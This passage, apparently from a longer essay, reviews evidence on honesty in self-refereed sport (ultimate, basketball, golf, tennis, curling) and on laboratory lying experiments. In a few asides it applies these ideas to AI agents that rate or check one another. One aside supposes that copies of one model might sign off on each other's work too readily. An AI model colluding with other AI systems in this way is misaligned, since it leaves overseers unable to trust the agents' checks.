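The data can't support Amoroso and colleagues' conclusion that self-refereeing promotes ethical behaviour, because there were no games with referees to compare with and the scale makes an average near 10 likely whatever the players do. Raters compare their opponents with a normal game, so normal behaviour would score 10 whether players in a normal game told the truth about every foul or lied about one in five. Organisers also tell inexperienced teams not to give very high or low scores without a clear reason, which pulls the ratings further towards the middle. In an earlier paper, Amoroso and other colleagues found positive ratings in the open, women's and mixed divisions of a joint junior championship, but an average on this scale is no better as evidence of honesty among juniors.

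Teams also score their opponents just after an hour or more of trying to beat them. A team that lost on a disputed call may rate its opponents harshly even if the call was right. The study compares events and divisions but not winners and losers, so it can't show how large this effect is. It mentions a belief, never formally tested, that teams with poor spirit tend to be the stronger ones. That could be true, or losing teams could be giving low scores to the teams that beat them.

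The ratings may depend on the rater as well as on the behaviour. At the club championship, teams in the open division averaged 10.8 and women's teams 10.2. The paper's abstract calls the differences between divisions insignificant, but its results section reports this one as statistically significant. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that women may rate breaches more harshly, or that players judge the same assertive behaviour more severely from women. Women's teams could also have behaved slightly worse, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

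An even more basic limit is that players can only rate what they noticed. A defender who touched the receiver's hand but convincingly denied it and apologised for the misunderstanding might still get top marks for communication.

The ratings are probably more useful for finding unusual teams than for measuring how honest the sport is. If a typical team's scores vary by about 1.9 points from game to game, a single rating of 8 means little. An average of 8 over seven games would be almost four standard errors below the overall average, which is hard to attribute to chance. The organisers used the scores in much this way, following up with teams that showed signs of poor spirit. But averaging won't remove a bias that all of a team's raters share, which could happen when a team wins all seven games and is rated only by opponents it has just beaten.

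The same cautions would apply to AI agents that rate each other after a shared task. A designer would at least want to know whether agents that got worse outcomes give lower ratings. Unlike a spirit captain, the designer could also check a sample of ratings against the logs.

### Can a competitor also be the referee?

Under the rules, players act as referees whenever the teams disagree, and they should be truthful and objective even about a call that might decide the game they are trying to win. Whether people can do this is partly a philosophical question about what playing a game involves. One view is that games are a separate world, in which deceiving an opponent is part of the contest and someone else is responsible for fairness. Psychologists use the term "bracketed morality" for a related idea, that people tend to accept behaviour in sport that they would condemn elsewhere and to reason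 about it less maturely. Amoroso and colleagues trace this idea to work by Shields and Bredemeier.

The case for self-refereeing is that it removes an excuse for cheating. A footballer who hides a handball can think that spotting it is the referee's job, but an ultimate player who denies a foul has to lie directly to another player about something they both felt. If this argument is right, ultimate players should regard a dishonest call as real cheating, and the temptation to make one shouldn't grow much in more important matches.

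*Psychological Predictors of Cheating in Ultimate Frisbee* (Fozzard, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Huddersfield, offers some evidence on both points. Fozzard recruited players through Facebook and Reddit groups about ultimate and analysed anonymous questionnaires from 828 of them. They came from 50 countries, though nearly half were American and a quarter British. About 70% were men, most were experienced, and half had played at club level.

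The survey responses fit the first prediction well. Most respondents (84%) agreed that misusing the spirit system counts as cheating. Most also thought that the system maintains fairness well (79%) and that players generally use it fairly (86%). Only a quarter thought the sport would benefit from referees, and about half disagreed.

About 6% of the players admitted that they were likely to misuse the self-officiating system. Most players rejected misuse in both important matches and fun tournaments, but less strongly in important matches. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the average answer was 1.60 for important matches and 1.35 for fun tournaments. In terms of the reporting inequality, players give up more by being honest in an important match, and for some players the lying cost doesn't rise with it.

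The true share of players who would cheat is probably higher than 6%. People who join online groups about ultimate are likely to care about its ideals, and most people dislike calling themselves cheats, even anonymously. Fozzard also asked players about past misuse only if they said they were likely to misuse the system, so someone who had cheated once and regretted it would not have been asked. Even at 6%, if these players were spread at random, there would be about a 58% chance that at least one of the 14 people on the field was willing to cheat.

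Two traits predicted who was likely to cheat, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends) and a low score on a scale of compliance with rules. The second result is less informative because the scale includes the statement "I never break the rules of my sport", and people who disagree with it have largely admitted to the behavior Fozzard was trying to predict. Narcissism and psychopathy did not predict cheating once the other traits were in the model. Neither did honesty-humility, although players who scored low on it were somewhat more likely to say they would misuse the system in an important match. Its effect probably overlaps with those of Machiavellianism and rule compliance.

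Answers to Fozzard's questions about making calls show that honest players have reasons not to make them. Some 30% said they were unlikely to make or contest a call because they didn't want to disrupt the flow of the game, and 23% because they dislike confrontation. Only about 6% gave fear of a bad spirit score as a reason. That is reassuring, because a rating system that deterred justified calls would do harm, but it also suggests that the scores may do little to discourage unjustified ones.

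Self-refereeing seems to create a strong shared norm without removing the effect of competition. We can't tell from the survey whether self-refereeing produced the norm or whether people who dislike cheating choose to play ultimate.

### Observers and advisers

USA Ultimate, the sport's national body in the United States, adds neutral officials called observers at a handful of high-profile tournaments. Observers make some calls, such as whether a player was out of bounds, and handle time limits and misconduct. Players still call fouls themselves, but an observer can rule on a foul if the players can't quickly agree or if they ask for help. USA Ultimate's *2026-27 Official Rules of Ultimate Tracked Changes* (2025) still places the responsibility for fair play on players.

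International championships use game advisers, who usually work in pairs. Advisers keep time, explain the rules and describe what they saw if a player asks, but the players make the decision. An adviser who didn't see the play clearly should say so and not guess. If the players agree on an outcome that the adviser thinks is wrong, the adviser should not intervene. WFDF wants players to settle calls themselves, even if they sometimes get them wrong.

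The advice has some force because advisers should treat ignoring it without a good reason as a form of cheating. They report serious or repeated problems to a tournament committee, which can deduct points, reverse results or exclude a team. A first report of dangerous play or cheating usually brings no penalty, but the committee is much more likely to act if the behaviour continues in later games. Elite ultimate therefore has a central enforcer, with graduated sanctions and a record that covers the whole tournament, although the players still decide each call.

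The main argument for observers is that they can end a dispute on the field. Ratings and most of the committee's decisions come after the game, too late for a team that has lost a final on a false call. A neutral person with a good view can also help two honest players who saw different things. WFDF accepts that officials are useful in high-profile games with many spectators. Its reasons for not giving them the final say include the sport's identity and unusual appeal, and the cost and difficulty of finding officials for every event.

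Whether observers make players more honest depends on how accurate the observers are. Take the defender from the earlier example, who knows they tripped the receiver. With no observer, denying the foul cuts the other team's chance of scoring from 70% to 50%. Suppose instead that an observer rules on the dispute, and that a ruling of no foul leaves the disc with the defender's team. If the observer is right 80% of the time, the other team's chance of scoring after a denial is 0.8 × 70%, or 56%, so lying still helps the defender, but less than it would with no observer. If the observer is right only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 42%, and lying helps more than it would with no observer. The observer has to be right more than about 71% of the time to make lying less attractive.

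Because a replay is a compromise, it gives a liar only part of what is at stake, whereas an observer's ruling can give the liar all of it. Observers are therefore a good choice for line calls, which a well-placed person can see clearly, but a riskier one for light contact that only the two players felt. The American division of labour between players and observers roughly follows this logic, except that observers also rule on fouls when the players can't agree.

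Players who know that an observer will decide may also feel less responsible for telling the truth, and may start presenting a case to the observer when they should be talking to each other. This is a plausible guess, but neither Fozzard nor Amoroso and colleagues compared games with and without observers. Fozzard did find that players who said they would misuse the system in an important match were more likely to think that ultimate would benefit from referees, perhaps because they expect others to behave as they would. Adding officials can also fail for practical reasons. In curling, the organisers sent in umpires and then withdrew them.

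### How pickup basketball players argue

Pickup basketball has far less formal structure than ultimate. People turn up at a court, form teams and call their own fouls, without captains, ratings or a tournament committee. *Basketball in the Key of Law* (2013), an ethnography by the sociologist Michael DeLand, examines how players handle the disputes that these calls cause.

DeLand follows a dispute through its stages. A player first has to perceive some contact as a foul, even though basketball involves a lot of contact that nobody minds. The player then calls the foul, an opponent may contest it, and they argue until somebody gives up. Their reasoning resembles legal argument, with appeals to rules about what counts as a foul and to how players treated similar contact before.

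An appeal to earlier cases can restrain dishonest players even without a referee. Teams take turns attacking, so a player who insists that a slight touch on the arm is a foul will soon have to defend under the same standard. Ultimate has a written principle that players should make calls consistently throughout a game and shouldn't start calling small breaches near the end because the score is close. Game advisers generally have to ignore earlier plays, but they may remind players to be consistent.

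But precedent helps only when the players agree on what happened. If both accept that there was a touch on the arm but disagree about whether it was a foul, an earlier case may settle the matter. If one of them says there was no touch, the outcome depends on who is more believable or more stubborn. Players who hate confrontation, as nearly a quarter of those in Fozzard's survey do, are then at a disadvantage. Ultimate's replay rule partly protects them, because a player can't win the whole dispute just by refusing to give in.

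A player's concession is poor evidence that a call was right. The player may have been persuaded, or may just want to get on with the game because people are waiting. Concessions would be even weaker evidence among AI agents, because a model can keep arguing without getting tired, and one that gives way may have been trained to be agreeable. A system that settled disputes by waiting for one agent to concede would favour whichever agent its developer had made more persistent.

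DeLand's method is good at showing how players reach an agreement, which ratings and questionnaires barely capture. It can't show how often the agreed version was true, because an ethnographer at the side of the court has no better view of the contact than the players do. People who argue in bad faith can also use rules and precedents skilfully. Still, the arguments let players who don't trust each other's eyesight or honesty keep the game going.

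## Surveys and incidents in golf, tennis and curling

In golf, often only the player sees what happened, whereas a foul in pickup basketball has at least two witnesses who can argue about it. McKenzie (2009) points out in *Driven to Cheat*, an economics honors thesis at Duke University, that members of the same group may be hundreds of yards apart with trees and hills between them. Even officials at professional tournaments keep their distance to avoid disturbing the players.

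### Golf penalties and handicaps

A golfer who accidentally nudges the ball while preparing to hit it from the rough must put it back and add a penalty stroke. Another player, the marker, signs the golfer's scorecard after the round, but can vouch only for what they saw.

Golfers can also cheat through their handicaps. A handicap is the number of strokes a golfer may subtract from their score so that players of unequal ability can compete, and it is based on the scores they have previously submitted. Suppose a golfer usually takes 90 strokes and has a handicap of 18, which gives a net score of 72. If they raise their handicap to 22 by leaving out their best rounds or missing putts on purpose, the same 90 strokes give a net score of 68. Golfers call this sandbagging. A marker who watches for uncounted strokes won't catch it, because a sandbagger wants the earlier scores to be high, and deliberate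 misses are hard to prove.

*Sandbagging* (Sachau, Simmering and colleagues, 2014) studied over 2,400 active recreational golfers. The vast majority said they would be unwilling to inflate their handicaps, even if many others were doing it and nobody would catch them. With no chance of detection, only the lying cost is left in the reporting inequality, so these golfers were in effect claiming that their lying cost was high enough to keep them honest.

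However, a golfer who would submit false scores might also give false answers to a questionnaire, so the study probably missed some golfers who would sandbag. Those who admitted they would were more likely than the others to think sandbagging was common. They may have been excusing themselves, or they may play at clubs where it really is common.

### How golfers judge themselves and others

McKenzie tried to measure this kind of self-flattery. The thesis describes 23 situations in which a golfer could break a rule, such as kicking the ball out from behind a tree. In an online survey, some golfers estimated how often they would do it themselves, and others estimated how often the average person would. About half of each group imagined a friendly Sunday round, and the rest imagined a club championship with a trophy for the winner.

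| How often the golfer would break the rule | Friendly round | Club championship |
|---|---|---|
| Golfers' estimates for themselves | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| Golfers' estimates for the average person | 24.0% | 22.0% |

If the golfers were typical and everyone answered accurately, the two rows would be about the same. Golfers may understate their own cheating, overstate other people's, or both, and the survey can't show which because nobody watched them play. The true rate could also be higher or lower than both numbers. The difference between a friendly round and a championship was small enough to be due to chance.

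Golfers' answers varied widely between situations, which the averages don't show. They said they would take a mulligan (replay a bad shot without counting it) 27% of the time on the first tee, but only 4% of the time on the ninth. They would lower their score for a hole 10% of the time just after finishing it, but 0.5% of the time after the whole round. The golfer gains about the same amount in both situations of each pair, so reluctance to lie seems to depend heavily on the act as well as on the person. Another 139 golfers rated how moral each act was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with how often people said they would do it.

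McKenzie concludes that golfers follow their own moral code even when they know the rules. That is plausible, but many friendly groups openly allow a mulligan on the first tee, so some of the 10.7% is probably custom rather than cheating.

Golfers also seem to explain other people's behaviour differently from their own. They expected the average person to move a ball from behind a tree more often with a club than by hand, although other golfers had rated the two acts as about equally immoral. McKenzie's explanation is that bending down to pick up a ball is easier to notice than moving it with a club. The golfers gave similarly low figures for themselves on both acts. In terms of the inequality, they think other people comply because they might be caught, while they themselves comply out of conscience.

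The wording of a question can also change the answer greatly. McKenzie cites a 2002 survey of 401 executives in which 82% admitted to having ever cheated at golf, while only 1% admitted to being dishonest in business. The 82% figure is compatible with golfers cheating on a tenth of their opportunities, since someone who has played for twenty years has had thousands of them.

Surveys can avoid the need for confessions by asking golfers about other people's cheating. In January 2025, National Club Golfer, a British magazine, published a survey of 3,250 of its newsletter readers. It reported that over 2,000 of them knew of or suspected cheats, but it got this total by adding up the ticks for three statements, and readers could tick more than one. Since 1,486 readers said they weren't aware of any deliberate cheat at their club, at most 1,764 can have known of one there or suspected one.

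Even the corrected figure doesn't show how many golfers cheat. If a club has 500 members and one notorious cheat, all the others could truthfully say they know of a cheat, and the rate of cheating would be 0.2%. The survey is better evidence about whether golfers can prove that someone cheated. About 40% of readers said their club had a few known cheats but they couldn't prove it, and only 16% said they had proved it.

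Some readers also described what happened when they did have proof. In one story, a player claimed to have found his marked ball 30 metres closer to the hole, but then a member of his group found the original. Nobody would sign his card, and he didn't turn up for the second day. A scorecard needs another player's signature, so golfers can impose a serious sanction by refusing to sign. A team of AI agents could have a similar rule that no agent's work counts until another agent has signed for it, although copies of one model might sign too readily.

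All these surveys depend on what people are willing to say about cheating, a problem that anonymous lying tasks in the laboratory avoid.

### Error and bias in tennis line calls

A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be lying, or may have seen it land out. The psychologist George Mather studied how much of the disagreement over line calls honest error could explain. His paper *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008) compared players' challenges with electronic measurements of where balls bounced at 15 professional tournaments in 2006 and 2007. According to the University of Sussex's *Science uncovers the ins and outs of tennis line calls* (2008), players and line judges could locate the bounce of a ball travelling at up to 50 metres per second to within a few centimetres, with line judges more accurate than players. Because perception has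 this limit, even people with nothing to gain will make some wrong calls.

Error of this kind should go in both directions equally often, while a bias, even an honest one, favours one direction. According to *In game of tennis, seeing isn't always believing* (2008), David Whitney and other researchers at the University of California, Davis, argued that people see a moving object slightly ahead of where it is, so referees make more mistakes when they call balls "out" than "in". The Tennis Club's *Line Calls* reports that 70 of the 83 wrong calls the researchers found at Wimbledon in 2007 were balls wrongly called out. Mather found no such constant error in the challenge data and thinks the bias may not be strong.

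This disagreement affects how to judge players' calls. If neutral officials make more wrong "out" calls than wrong "in" calls, an honest player might do so too, and an opponent could mistake this for cheating. Better evidence of cheating would be that a player's calls get worse on important points, or that the player makes many more wrong "out" calls than a line judge would on the same balls.

The rule that doubt favours the opponent helps with both error and suspicion. Suppose an honest player's judgement of where a ball lands is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The table shows how often that player would call a ball out under two rules.

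| Where the ball lands | Player calls "out" if it looks out at all | Player calls "out" only if it looks at least 3 cm out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm in | 25% | 5% |
| 2 cm out | 75% | 37% |

The stricter rule cuts wrong "out" calls on these balls from 25% to 5%. But the player also lets 63% of the balls that land 2 cm out go uncalled, up from 25%, so the calls become less accurate overall. Nearly all the mistakes now favour the opponent, who has no reason to complain about them.

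The rule also makes repeated bad calls much stronger evidence of cheating. If ten balls land 2 cm in, an honest player who calls out every ball that looks out will get three or more wrong about 48% of the time. With the 3 cm margin, this happens about 1% of the time. The margin also gives some protection against honest bias. If the player sees every ball 1 cm further out than it lands, wrong calls on these balls rise from 5% to only 9%.

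AI agents that report each other's breaches face the same trade-off. With a high threshold for reporting, more breaches go unreported, but false reports are rare enough that the other agents can treat a series of them as misconduct.

### Complaints from junior tennis

Zoe Howard, a 15-year-old competitive player, described frequent cheating in Sports Illustrated's *A first-hand experience with cheating and lost trust in junior tennis*. Her account can't show how common cheating is, because it comes from one player, who had a stake in the calls and often a worse view of them than the opponent who made them. She also says that she has made honest mistakes, that opponents have corrected calls in her favour, and that players sometimes want a ball to be out so badly that they see it land out.

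The account is more useful on how disputes are settled. One or two umpires usually cover six to 15 courts, and in the United States they can overrule a call only if they were watching and are certain it was wrong. When Howard protested a call on set point, the umpire told her to trust her opponent. In France, the tournament director typically tells the players to replay the point. Howard thinks this is fairer in some ways but encourages players to contest points they have lost, a weakness shared by ultimate's replay rule.

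Going back to the last agreed score can help a liar even more. Howard once won three points in a row from 15–30 to take a game, but her opponent claimed that the score was deuce. The two agreed only on the earlier 15–30, so the umpire restarted the game there, which was better for the opponent than the score she had claimed. A fallback that discards everything in dispute gives a player who is behind a reason to dispute as much as possible.

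Howard has also heard of coaches who tell players to "cheat back" after a bad call. This sanction needs no umpire, but honest errors can trigger it, as in Kandori's model. A player who retaliates after the first wrong call will eventually retaliate against an honest opponent, who then has a real grievance.

### The curling dispute at the 2026 Winter Olympics

In curling, two teams take turns sliding granite stones down a sheet of ice towards a target. A player must let go of the stone before it reaches a marking called the hog line. Under World Curling's *The Rules of Curling and Rules of Competition* (2026), players who realise they have broken a rule should be the first to say so. If players touch their own moving stone before it nears the target, their team must remove it.

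A team has little material reason to admit touching a stone, because it loses the stone whether it admits the touch or an umpire sees it. When r and F are equal, the reporting inequality becomes r(1 − p) ≤ c, so if c is zero, a player gains by staying silent unless detection is certain. Golf's disqualification for hiding a penalty is a far stronger threat.

The dispute began on Friday 13 February, when Sweden's men played Canada. After two of the ten ends, or rounds, Oskar Eriksson of Sweden asked an official whether players could touch a stone again after releasing it. Ben Hebert of Canada replied that he had seen Eriksson do it. According to NBC Olympics (2026), video appeared to show Canada's Marc Kennedy letting go of a stone and then nudging it with his index finger. Umpires watched the deliveries for three ends and recorded no violations. After the ninth end Eriksson accused Kennedy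 directly, and Kennedy swore at him. Canada won 8–6.

On Saturday World Curling, the sport's governing body, responded with *Rule violations clarification following men's session four in Cortina* (2026). It said that players may not touch the granite while the stone is moving forward, and that it does not use video to revisit decisions. Umpires at the ends of the sheets could not see every delivery, so from that afternoon two officials would move between the four sheets to watch deliveries. The only sanction it announced over Friday's game was a verbal warning for bad language.

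That same afternoon, officials removed a stone thrown by Rachel Homan, captain of Canada's women's team, and on Sunday morning they removed one thrown by Bobby Lammie of Great Britain. World Curling then met representatives of the national Olympic committees. It announced in *Umpire monitoring protocol updated following meeting with team representatives* (2026) that from Sunday evening umpires would monitor deliveries only when a team asked, and then for at least three ends.

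### What the two sides held

The Swedes said Kennedy had let go of the handle and then kept a finger on the granite as the stone crossed the line. Huang (2026) reports in *A curling scandal rocks Olympic ice* that their captain, Niklas Edin, argued that nobody could do this without feeling it and that very light pressure can change a stone's speed. Eriksson added that the officials had at first misread the rules and thought players were allowed to touch any part of the stone again.

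Kennedy told Eriksson during the game that he hadn't done it once. Afterwards he said that he had never tried to gain an advantage by cheating. That is a claim about intent, and it could be true even if he had touched the stone. He also pointed out that sensors in the handle detect a late release. But they don't detect a finger on the granite, so they couldn't settle the accusation. Some people in the sport blamed the Swedes for accusing a player directly instead of leaving it to the two captains.

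Players also disagreed about whether a touch matters. Ben Stringer, a Canadian curler who has played against Kennedy, said in CTV News's *Marc Kennedy's Olympic stone touch now banned* (2026) that a poke would probably hurt the finger more than it affected the stone. Rough arithmetic gives Edin's argument some support. If a 19 kg stone is moving at 2 metres per second, pushing it for a tenth of a second with a force equal to the weight of 100 grams speeds it up by about 0.26%. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the stone would travel about 15 cm further over the 28 metres to the target. That can decide an end, but the player would have to know in advance that the stone needed the push.

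### Adding an enforcer midway

*Trying to tame the Olympic controversy, World Curling sent in the umps* (Associated Press, 2026) describes two removals in about a day as an exceptionally high number. They could mean that players had been getting away with touches all along, or that the new officials made mistakes. *Winter Olympics hit by 'double-touching' curling controversy* (Ford, 2026) reports that Canada's coach, Paul Webster, called the new officials untrained. The Canadian men's captain, Brad Jacobs, said that Lammie had done nothing wrong. Nobody had counted touches before the officials arrived, so there is no earlier figure to compare the two removals with.

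The three ends without a violation on Friday are weak evidence too. Each player throws two stones per end, so the umpires saw Kennedy throw six. If he had been touching one stone in five, they would still have had a 26% chance of seeing no violation, even if he hadn't known they were watching. He did know, and he later used their silence as an argument for his innocence. An umpire who misses a breach can be worse than no umpire at all, as with observers in ultimate.

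The timing made the officials look partial. They arrived the day after an accusation against Canada, the first stone they removed was Canadian, and Jacobs said the Canadians felt targeted. Announcing the same checks before the tournament would have avoided at least this complaint. The withdrawal shows that the teams preferred to play without umpires, not that curlers are more honest without them. Players gave reasons that fit an honest sport, such as pride in policing themselves and the view that an accidental graze isn't cheating, but players who benefited from lax enforcement could have given the same reasons.

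A weakness of monitoring on request is that a team has to show it distrusts its opponents before anyone will watch them, and the opponents then know when to be careful.

World Curling's president thought that clear communication and firm adherence to the rules had handled the controversies effectively, according to the minutes of a board meeting on 18 February (World Curling, 2026). The Curling News' *Infamous Curling Finger Poke Banned From Competition* (2026), however, concluded that the changes to enforcement during the tournament had backfired.

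Part of the problem was that the rules were unclear. They required players to deliver the stone "using the handle", which World Curling interpreted in February as a ban on touching the granite. But according to Curling Canada's *Universality has come to curling's rulebook*, the rules had not explicitly forbidden it. Even an honest player has no reason to report an act they believe is legal.

The rules that took effect on 1 September 2026 forbid players from touching the granite once the stone has passed the tee line, which runs through the centre of the target at the throwing end. Players may still touch the handle again before the hog line. Hans Frauenlob, a member of the commission that drafts the rules, told The Curling News that they had made the rule as clear as they reasonably could for a part of the game that is difficult to officiate. A touch on the granite is no easier to see than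 before, and the team that threw the stone still has to remove it. Umpires can intervene at any time and decide any dispute between the teams.

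## Laboratory experiments on honesty among people

In curling, nobody can check afterwards whether a player's finger touched the stone, and nobody knows how often it happens. Laboratory experiments usually can't identify individual liars either, but they can estimate how many people lie. In the standard task, people roll a die in private and earn money according to the number they report. Each person can lie without being caught, but the experimenter knows how often each number should come up in a large group and can compare the reports with those frequencies.

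### Counting liars without catching any

Suppose 60 people each roll a die once and win a prize only if they report a six. About 10 of them should roll a six. If 25 report one, about 15 of the 50 who didn't roll a six, or 30%, must have lied. The 10 who rolled a six had no need to lie, but if they resemble the others, about 3 of them would have lied after a different roll. The group therefore contains about 18 people willing to lie, of whom about 15 did.

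The estimate is rough because the true number of sixes could easily be from 5 to 15, which would mean 10 to 20 liars. But an honest group of 60 would almost never report 25 sixes.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, introduced this task with students in Zurich. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions encouraged students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so the die on the desk gave nothing away. If everyone had been honest, each payoff would have made up about 16.7% of the reports. The 389 students who did the basic version for the first time reported these payoffs:

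| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

The 6.4% of students who reported earning nothing were presumably honest. Honest students roll all six numbers equally often, so they made up about six times 6.4%, or 39%, of the group. At most 22% were willing to lie for the full 5 francs, by the same calculation that gave 18 would-be liars in the example.

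Surprisingly, 27% reported 4 francs, so some students evidently lied but didn't take all they could. They may have wanted the lie to look believable, or they may just have been modest. To test for modesty, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 other students choose any payoff without rolling a die. Of these, 29 took 5 francs and four took 4, so modesty probably explains only a small part of the 4-franc reports.

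The students' reports followed much the same pattern when the payoffs tripled, when the experimenters couldn't tell who had made which report, and when lying took money from another participant. The last result is discouraging for sport, where a false call always harms someone else, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Being honest and looking honest

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies that used similar tasks, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the highest payoff was $1 and honest reports would have earned 50 cents on average, participants took home about 62 cents. The most people could earn by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and within this range the amount hardly affected their honesty. A larger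 prize, such as a championship, might still affect it.

The evidence on whether experience affects honesty is mixed. Among 111 students who took part in the Zurich experiment twice, the share reporting 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%. Across the 90 studies, however, people who made repeated reports claimed slightly less.

Abeler and colleagues then tried to find out why people are so honest. They worked out what a wide range of explanations would predict and ran new experiments with over 1,600 people to tell the explanations apart.

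The researchers tested one explanation, that each person has a lying cost, as in the reporting inequality, that depends only on the truth and the lie. They had people draw from an urn and varied the share of winning draws. When the share rose from 10% to 60%, the proportion of people with losing draws who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. The lie was the same in both cases, so such a cost can't explain the change.

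A concern for appearing honest can explain this. Suppose 100 people draw and 30% of the losers lie. If 10 people really win, 27 of the 37 reported wins are false, so anyone who reports a win looks suspicious. If 60 people really win, only 12 of the 72 reported wins are false, so a liar attracts much less suspicion.

But people don't care only about appearances. If they did, we would often expect everyone to give the same report, and this never happened in the 90 studies. Abeler and colleagues also tested whether people try to match what they think others do. They changed participants' expectations of how many others would report a win. These expectations shifted by more than 20 percentage points, but participants' own reports barely changed.

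In another test, a computer made the draws, so the researchers could compare each report with the truth. People exaggerated less than when nobody could check, even though the procedure kept them anonymous. Only two of the models that the researchers considered fit all the results, though others might too. In both, people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

This suggests that players' reluctance to lie depends partly on how suspicious the lie would look. Calling a tennis ball out when it landed on the line looks like a mistake, but making the same call on a ball well inside the court looks like cheating. Rules that make dishonest calls easier to tell from honest ones, such as the tennis rule that players must give their opponent the benefit of the doubt, could therefore improve honesty even without penalties.

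### Following a rule that benefits nobody

A player can also break a rule without saying anything false. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) studied this using a rule with no purpose. Participants, most of them Americans recruited online, had to move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light. They started with 20 units of money, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit every second. The stated rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Waiting cost them about half of their money and helped nobody, and nothing happened to those who didn't wait.

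About 70% of participants waited at the traffic light. The share fell to 58% among people who first had to answer questions about how much waiting would cost them, so some of those who waited without being asked had probably not thought about the money. In a version without a traffic light, a similar share, 60%, waited for a cross to disappear, so habits from real roads don't explain much of the result.

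Gächter and colleagues wanted to separate respect for the rule itself from expectations about other people and concern for them. They asked some participants whether they would follow the rule and wait if few or nearly all others did, or if few or nearly all others disapproved of breaking it. In other versions, breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and some of these also added a risk of losing all the money earned in the task.

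| What changed | Share who followed the rule |
|---|---|
| From few others following the rule to nearly all | 36% → 60% |
| From few others disapproving of a breach to nearly all | 40% → 60% |
| From no harm to a cancelled donation | 55% → 61% |
| From no penalty to a 10% chance of losing everything | 61% → 62% |
| From a 10% to a 90% chance of losing everything | 62% → 78% |

About 23% of participants would wait whatever others did or thought. Gächter and colleagues treat this as a minimum estimate of the share who respect the rule for its own sake. Expectations of others changed the behaviour of about as many other participants, and concern for others had a smaller effect. That effect might be larger in a tennis match, because the person who loses the point is on the other side of the net.

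The weak penalty failed for the reason deterrence theory would suggest. A 10% chance of losing everything reduces a rule-breaker's earnings by a tenth on average, much less than waiting does. But even when the chance was 90% and waiting clearly paid better, 22% of people broke the rule.

The experiments tested one arbitrary rule, mainly on one online platform. The researchers collected the data between 2014 and 2018 and did not preregister their plans. The rule came from an experimenter, whereas in self-officiated sport the rules come from a governing body or the players. People may respect a rule more or less depending on who set it.

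### Partners who both gain from a lie

In stroke-play golf, the marker who signs a player's scorecard is usually a rival, who loses out if the score is falsely low. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied cases where the other person gains from the lie instead.

In one experiment, player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair did this 20 times. An honest B should match A's report one time in six on average, whatever A reports.

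The table compares this with other versions of the task. The last column estimates how often the second roll did not match but the player reported a match.

| Who rolled, and how B earned money | Matches reported | Failed matches reported as matches |
|---|---|---|
| A pair, both earning the matching number | 81.5% | 78% |
| A pair, with B earning €1 for any match | 61% | 53% |
| One person making both rolls | 55% | 46% |
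| A pair, with B earning €1 whatever happened | 41.5% | 30% |

Pairs with a shared interest lied far more than people working alone. Half of the B players in these pairs reported a match all 20 times, making no attempt to look honest. The A players influenced them. All five B players whose partner reported a six every time claimed a match every time, compared with five of the other 15. Each version of the experiment had only 20 pairs, but the main comparison gave similar results when it was repeated in Britain.

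Paying B a fixed amount removed B's own reason to lie, and false matches fell by more than half. The remaining false matches benefited only A. Removing A's reason to lie had nearly the same effect as removing B's, although B alone decided whether to report a match. People in B's position therefore seem to lie partly to benefit their partner.

Anyone who checks another person's work should therefore at least not earn more when it passes. A fixed payment helps but doesn't make the checker neutral, and a rival may be a better choice. A rival is tempted instead to report breaches that didn't happen, so the person being checked needs a way to contest the report.

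### Competition with the same money at stake

In experiments, competitors often cheat more than people working alone, but they can usually also gain more by cheating. Dato, Feess and Nieken (2024), in *Lying in competitive environments*, kept the financial gain from lying the same. Participants rolled a die at home and were asked to report HIGH for a 5 or 6 and LOW for anything else. In the two-person contest, whoever reported the better result won £1.20 and the other got £0.20. A random draw settled ties. Reporting HIGH instead of LOW raised a player's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever the opponent reported.

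In a second version, a random draw replaced the opponent's report, and a passive bystander received whichever prize the player didn't get. A lie therefore cost someone else the same amount of money, but the player had no competitor. In a third version, people played alone and a lie hurt no other participant. An honest group would report HIGH 33% of the time in every version.

The actual shares of people who reported HIGH were 57.4% in the contest, 49.6% with a bystander and 53.9% alone. After allowing for those who really rolled HIGH, about 36% of contestants who rolled LOW lied, compared with 24% of people with a bystander and 31% of people playing alone. The difference between the contest and the bystander version could have been due to chance (p = 0.073), but it was clearer after the researchers combined these results with later sessions (p = 0.007). They also departed from their preregistered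 plan by leaving out people who had twice answered a question about the rules wrongly.

Dato and colleagues conclude that wanting to win makes people lie more. But contestants did not lie significantly more than people who played alone, perhaps because reluctance to hurt an opponent partly offsets the desire to win. Real rivals who have trained for years probably want to win more than strangers who have each rolled a die. Still, the experiment suggests that competition alone need not destroy honesty. This fits the small difference McKenzie found between golfers' answers about friendly rounds and championships.

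Participants were also too pessimistic about each other, as McKenzie's golfers may have been. In each version, they guessed on average that more than half of the people who rolled LOW would lie, well above the estimated share who did.

### Seeing others cheat

In another part of the traffic-light study, participants first did the task alone and then again while watching between one and six other circles, which replayed what earlier participants had done. Among people who repeated the task without seeing anyone else, 77% waited. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered that share by about 8 percentage points, and when all six others broke the rule, it fell to 55%. Seeing everyone obey the rule didn't raise the share significantly. Seeing others break the rule still had some effect when people did the task alone again afterwards.

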